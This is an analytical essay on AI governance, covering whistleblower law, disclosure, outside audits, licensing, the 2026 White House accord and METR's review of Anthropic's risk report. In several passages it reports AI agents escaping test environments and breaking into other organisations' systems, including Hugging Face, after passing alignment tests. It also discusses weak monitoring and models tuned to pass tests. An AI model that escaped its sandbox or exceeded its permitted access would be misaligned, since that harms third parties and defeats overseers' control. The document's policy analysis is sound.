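AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. The problem is worse in AI than in most industries because evidence of a danger may itself help someone cause harm. For example, a test record that shows how to make a model plan a cyberattack would be useful to attackers as well as regulators.

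Most proposals limit who may receive a whistleblower's information. The U.S. Senate bill protects reports made to officials or within the company, but not reports to journalists or watchdog groups. The employees who signed the *Right to Warn* letter accepted that trade secrets need protection and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They asked companies for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and agreed to use it first. Until such a process existed, they wanted to stay free to warn the public.

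Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect public warnings when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent, but never when the information is classified. They concede that American law has no precedent for protecting employees who go straight to the public. The federal bill's narrower approach is easier to defend for technical details that an attacker could use. But it depends on an official who can understand the report, and Saunders did not know where to find one.

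OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is to distinguish whistleblowing from mishandling confidential information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later it was still defending the decision, citing a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests above safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

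*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an article by people who support whistleblowers, gives the researchers' side in more detail. Koch wrote it with Amber Scorah and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. They report that Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Jasmine Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni said he was told that he had lost the company's trust by "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". All three deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

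Koch and his co-authors think the dismissals show what is wrong with letting companies police themselves, because they came two days after OpenAI signed a voluntary accord promising outside audits. They also complain that OpenAI gave no further evidence for its accusation against the researchers. The timing looks bad, but OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about how the researchers handled information, and an outsider cannot settle the dispute without the messages in question.

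The federal bill would probably not have helped the three researchers, because an outside safety organisation is not on its list of permitted recipients. They also do not describe themselves as whistleblowers, since they say they were doing their jobs. Their case points to a different weakness, which is that a company can ask its staff to work with outside evaluators and later decide for itself that they shared too much. This will make other employees cautious even if OpenAI was right this time.

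On 5 October, a few days after the dismissals, former insiders testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic the month before, appeared voluntarily. Kokotajlo and Turner testified under subpoena, a legal order the council rarely uses. A subpoena can help a witness who has signed a confidentiality contract, because a company can less easily punish someone for giving answers the law required.

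Coxon said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Turner described sending Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. Two senior policy executives were still evaluating the proposals when Google signed the deal. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, relied on the company's own disclosure when he discussed the Hugging Face break-in. He said the agents involved had earned reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, and OpenAI took days to find out what they had done. The people who could have told the council more about that incident still worked at OpenAI. The federal bill would not clearly protect them if they volunteered to testify, because it covers testimony to Congress but does not mention city councils.

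## Transparency, outside audits and the case against waiting

Toner wanted a law requiring developers of "high-stakes" AI systems to disclose their training data, their tests for capabilities and safety, how they manage risk, how they use models internally, any real-world incidents and their safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such a law could require companies to give officials information that employees otherwise report at some risk to their careers, such as the fact that a safety review was skipped.

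Toner wanted to shrink the "information gap" between the leading companies and the government, so that Congress could notice changes in the technology and respond. Internal use belongs on the list because a model can do damage before its developer releases it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic disclosed these cases itself, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar ones, but a legal duty to disclose would also cover companies that preferred not to.

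### Auditors, researchers and courts

Disclosure still leaves lawmakers relying on the companies' own accounts. Toner therefore wanted the government to require outside audits for some AI systems and to set up a federal authority that could license the auditors. She called auditors a "middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency". A company would show confidential material, such as test records that could help an attacker, to a vetted outsider, who would check the company's claims without publishing the material.

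Toner did not say why auditors should need a licence, but accounting offers a good reason. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning large fees from it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to register and inspect the auditors of public companies. An AI auditor would probably also depend on fees from the company it checks, but a licence that the government could revoke would give it a reason to be strict.

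Auditors also need ways to measure AI systems. Toner asked for steady public funding, through agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for research into how these systems work and how to measure their progress. The government would also need people who could understand the results. In Hendrix's transcript, Senator Dick Durbin doubts that officials can regulate an industry without expertise close to its own, and Mitchell mentions that big technology companies offer million-dollar pay packages. Toner thought salaries were only part of the problem. She knew several people who wanted to work for the government but found its hiring process impossible, and others who got in but had to use very old computers. Congress could fix the hiring process and replace the computers for less than it would cost to match Google's pay.

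The last measure she proposed was to clarify who pays when AI causes harm. Senator John Kennedy asked whether existing law was good enough. Toner replied that it was very unclear how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and sell an AI system. The closest precedent, liability for faulty software, had not worked especially well. Clearer rules would give companies a reason to take care without officials having to specify every precaution.

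The law was still unclear two years later. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply to harm from chatbots. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that the company is not excused because the agents acted autonomously.

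### Licensing developers or licensing auditors

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework went further than Toner's list. It would require companies developing high-risk AI to get a licence, and an independent body with AI expertise would administer and enforce the law. Companies would have to disclose when they use AI and would be liable if their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm. Under Toner's proposal, only auditors would need a licence, and a developer could build any system as long as it disclosed enough and, in some cases, submitted to an audit.

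Toner praised the senators' work on the framework and did not present her list as an alternative to it. She also urged Congress to prepare stronger oversight for later, so she seems to have seen her own measures as a first stage.

Kennedy asked what good a licence would do. Harris compared AI developers to doctors and lawyers, who lose the right to practise if they violate their profession's code. Asked what the code should contain, he said that AI systems should not harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice. A regulator could not decide a licence application on that basis. It would need tests, and Toner had told the senators that nobody had agreed on any. Her order of events is therefore sensible if there is time for it, but if the shortest forecasts of AGI are right, Congress may still be on the first stage when it needs the second.

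For the later stage, Toner pointed to if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability. For example, if a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the company would first have to secure it against theft and stop users from using prompts to bypass its restrictions. Toner cited such policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule, because its more demanding requirements apply only once the model exists.

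Saunders also liked the approach because companies would know the requirements in advance. But he pointed out that no law enforced these policies, and he expected very difficult decisions once a company had spent billions of dollars on a system with unresolved safety problems. A company that wrote its own commitment can also rewrite it then. The approach also depends on a test that detects the relevant capability in time.

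### The arguments for waiting

AI companies often argue that the science of safety is too young for regulation, and there is a reasonable case for this. If nobody can measure how dangerous a model is, Congress has to write rules around whatever tests exist now. Developers will then train their models to pass those tests, and a pass may reassure the public about a model that is dangerous in some other way.

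Toner answered that the companies were not waiting for the science themselves. They kept finding ways to "turn the crank on money and talent", and their products already affected hundreds of millions of people. In her opening statement, she paraphrased them as admitting that they did not know how to prevent massive harm, then promising to be extra safe under relentless market pressure. This is a good reply for disclosure and research, because a company can report what tests it ran even if experts disagree about what they mean. It is less convincing for audits, because an auditor without an agreed standard can offer only an informed opinion.

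The second argument is that regulation slows innovation. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups, so rules for the industry's leaders may protect them from competition. Rules about how to build a system can also backfire. Mitchell, who favoured regulation, said a ban on inferring people's gender might stop a developer from checking whether its model discriminates by gender. She thought the government should set goals, such as privacy or fairness, and let researchers work out how to meet them.

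Toner agreed that heavy-handed rules can do damage, but thought other rules encourage innovation. She said that banks developed better card security when new rules made them pay for credit card fraud. She was unsure of the date, but Congress did limit cardholders' liability for unauthorised charges to $50 in 1970. The comparison works better for everyday harms than for catastrophes. Banks lose money to fraud all the time, so they can see whether a new precaution helps. An AI company may get no such feedback before a disaster, and afterwards it may be unable to pay for the damage.

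She also argued that people do not trust AI, citing surveys in which consumers were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI. She said light regulation could raise trust, and with it the revenue that companies spend on research. This argument is less convincing now, because distrust has evidently not deprived the industry of money. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure while many Americans fear the technology. Saunders made a stronger argument, that an AI disaster could set the industry back as Chernobyl did nuclear power.

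Hawley asked about China, which other witnesses had used to argue that Congress should do little or nothing. American rules bind American companies, and if a Chinese competitor is only months behind, the United States could lose its lead by spending a few months on compliance. A country with that lead might gain military advantages that are hard to reverse. Toner replied that China regulates its own AI sector heavily, has serious economic problems and has trouble getting advanced chips because of US export controls. In her written testimony, she concluded that Chinese developers were "far from being poised to overtake the United States".

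Chinese developers have not since overtaken the United States. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. President Donald Trump has said that the United States is "leading by a lot", which weakens the argument that it must avoid any rules to stay ahead.

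A company that is behind in computing capacity can still benefit from copying its rivals. According to CSET (2026), Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026 that there was strong evidence that some Chinese companies were using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, to benefit from American models. She recommended that companies share intelligence about threats and get help in monitoring for misuse, since both would also be useful against other dangers. Copying makes the American lead less secure than her 2024 testimony implied, but deregulation would not necessarily protect it. Copying also makes publishing technical details riskier, which strengthens her case for showing them to auditors in confidence.

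Hawley also questioned Toner at the April hearing. She told him that, as things stood, AI would be the winner of a race between the two countries. She wanted the American industry to stay ahead, but not if that meant losing control of the technology. Her argument will not persuade someone who doubts that AI could escape human control.

### What governments did with her proposals

Six days before the hearing, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies that train the largest models to report to it every quarter on their plans, security and safety tests. Toner's most concrete request was that Congress put such reporting into statute, which it did not do. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and the department never finalised the rule.

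The government kept testing models, but only with the companies' consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share models with the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, before and after release. Toner told Senator Alex Padilla that this sounded excellent in principle but that its success would depend on details such as timing and access. She expected most of the testing to happen in private, so she advised Congress to keep asking the institute whether it had the contracts, money and staff it needed. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

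State legislatures did more about disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report on risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. These laws cover much of Toner's list, but neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires an outside audit, although SB 53 does require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

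The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month over agents that broke out of their test environments. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing, so the first cases may show whether the EU can regulate models before release.

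In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents as a partnership with innovators. The order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly avoided any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

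Officials therefore have more of the information Toner wanted them to have. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so Congress and the public have little way to judge it. Blumenthal and Hawley, by contrast, proposed to license companies under a published law.

### Congress and the White House accord

By September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing powers well beyond Toner's six measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

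A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September to ask for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards. The coalition did not want Congress to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI (2026)).

Trump opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes consensus as elusive. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. This was probably the bill for mandatory safety reviews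 that a senator reportedly blocked on 29 September.

That same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord at the White House. The signatories did not include Amazon or Microsoft, which Toner had listed among the companies trying to build AGI.

The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the accord's four main clauses. The first commits companies to "robust internal controls" that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems. These controls apply during training as well as after release, which improves on a policy that begins at launch. But they are internal safeguards of the kind Toner called fragile, and each company decides what counts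 as robust. Duball notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

Under the second clause, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The clause gives the team no explicit right to delay a launch, which it would need when its findings threaten a release date.

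The third clause is the closest to Toner's proposals. Each company will work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company chooses the auditor, who needs no licence. A control can also operate as intended and still be too weak. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had planned without checking whether those tests would detect a dangerous model.

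Under the fourth clause, an independent board committee receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find. This would have helped Toner as a director, since she and her colleagues learned of some problems by accident. But the clause does not require the committee to share anything with the government or the public. The accord would therefore keep directors better informed but leave the information gap that Toner described to the senators largely unchanged.

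The companies face no penalty for breaking any of these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also said the companies would police each other because their businesses were at stake. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies had already taken or promised some of the measures.

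The accord's defenders have a better case than that summary suggests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start", and the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could give legislators a tested model to copy. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Congress was deadlocked, so without the accord there would realistically have been no national commitment to outside audits that week.

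Harris had answered part of this case in 2024, when he told the senators that earlier voluntary commitments at the White House were a positive step but had produced very little clear progress. He said laws need "shalls rather than mays", and he had watched lobbyists in California ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said after the signing that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord could still be useful if companies publish what their auditors find, because outsiders could then compare the companies.

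### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside review published three weeks later illustrates what such audits might achieve. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but its main reason was different. METR relied mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

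METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public learned that the published picture was too favourable without seeing the confidential examples, much as Toner described in her middle ground. METR also went beyond the question in the accord's third clause by asking whether the company's evidence was good enough to support its conclusion.

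METR's review could not settle whether the models were safe. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Licensing METR would not have changed that, because the review lacked the measurement science that Toner wanted the government to fund. METR also had no power to make Anthropic improve its monitoring or hold back a model. Because METR's agreement depended mainly on the limits of the models Anthropic had in July, each more capable model will need a new review.
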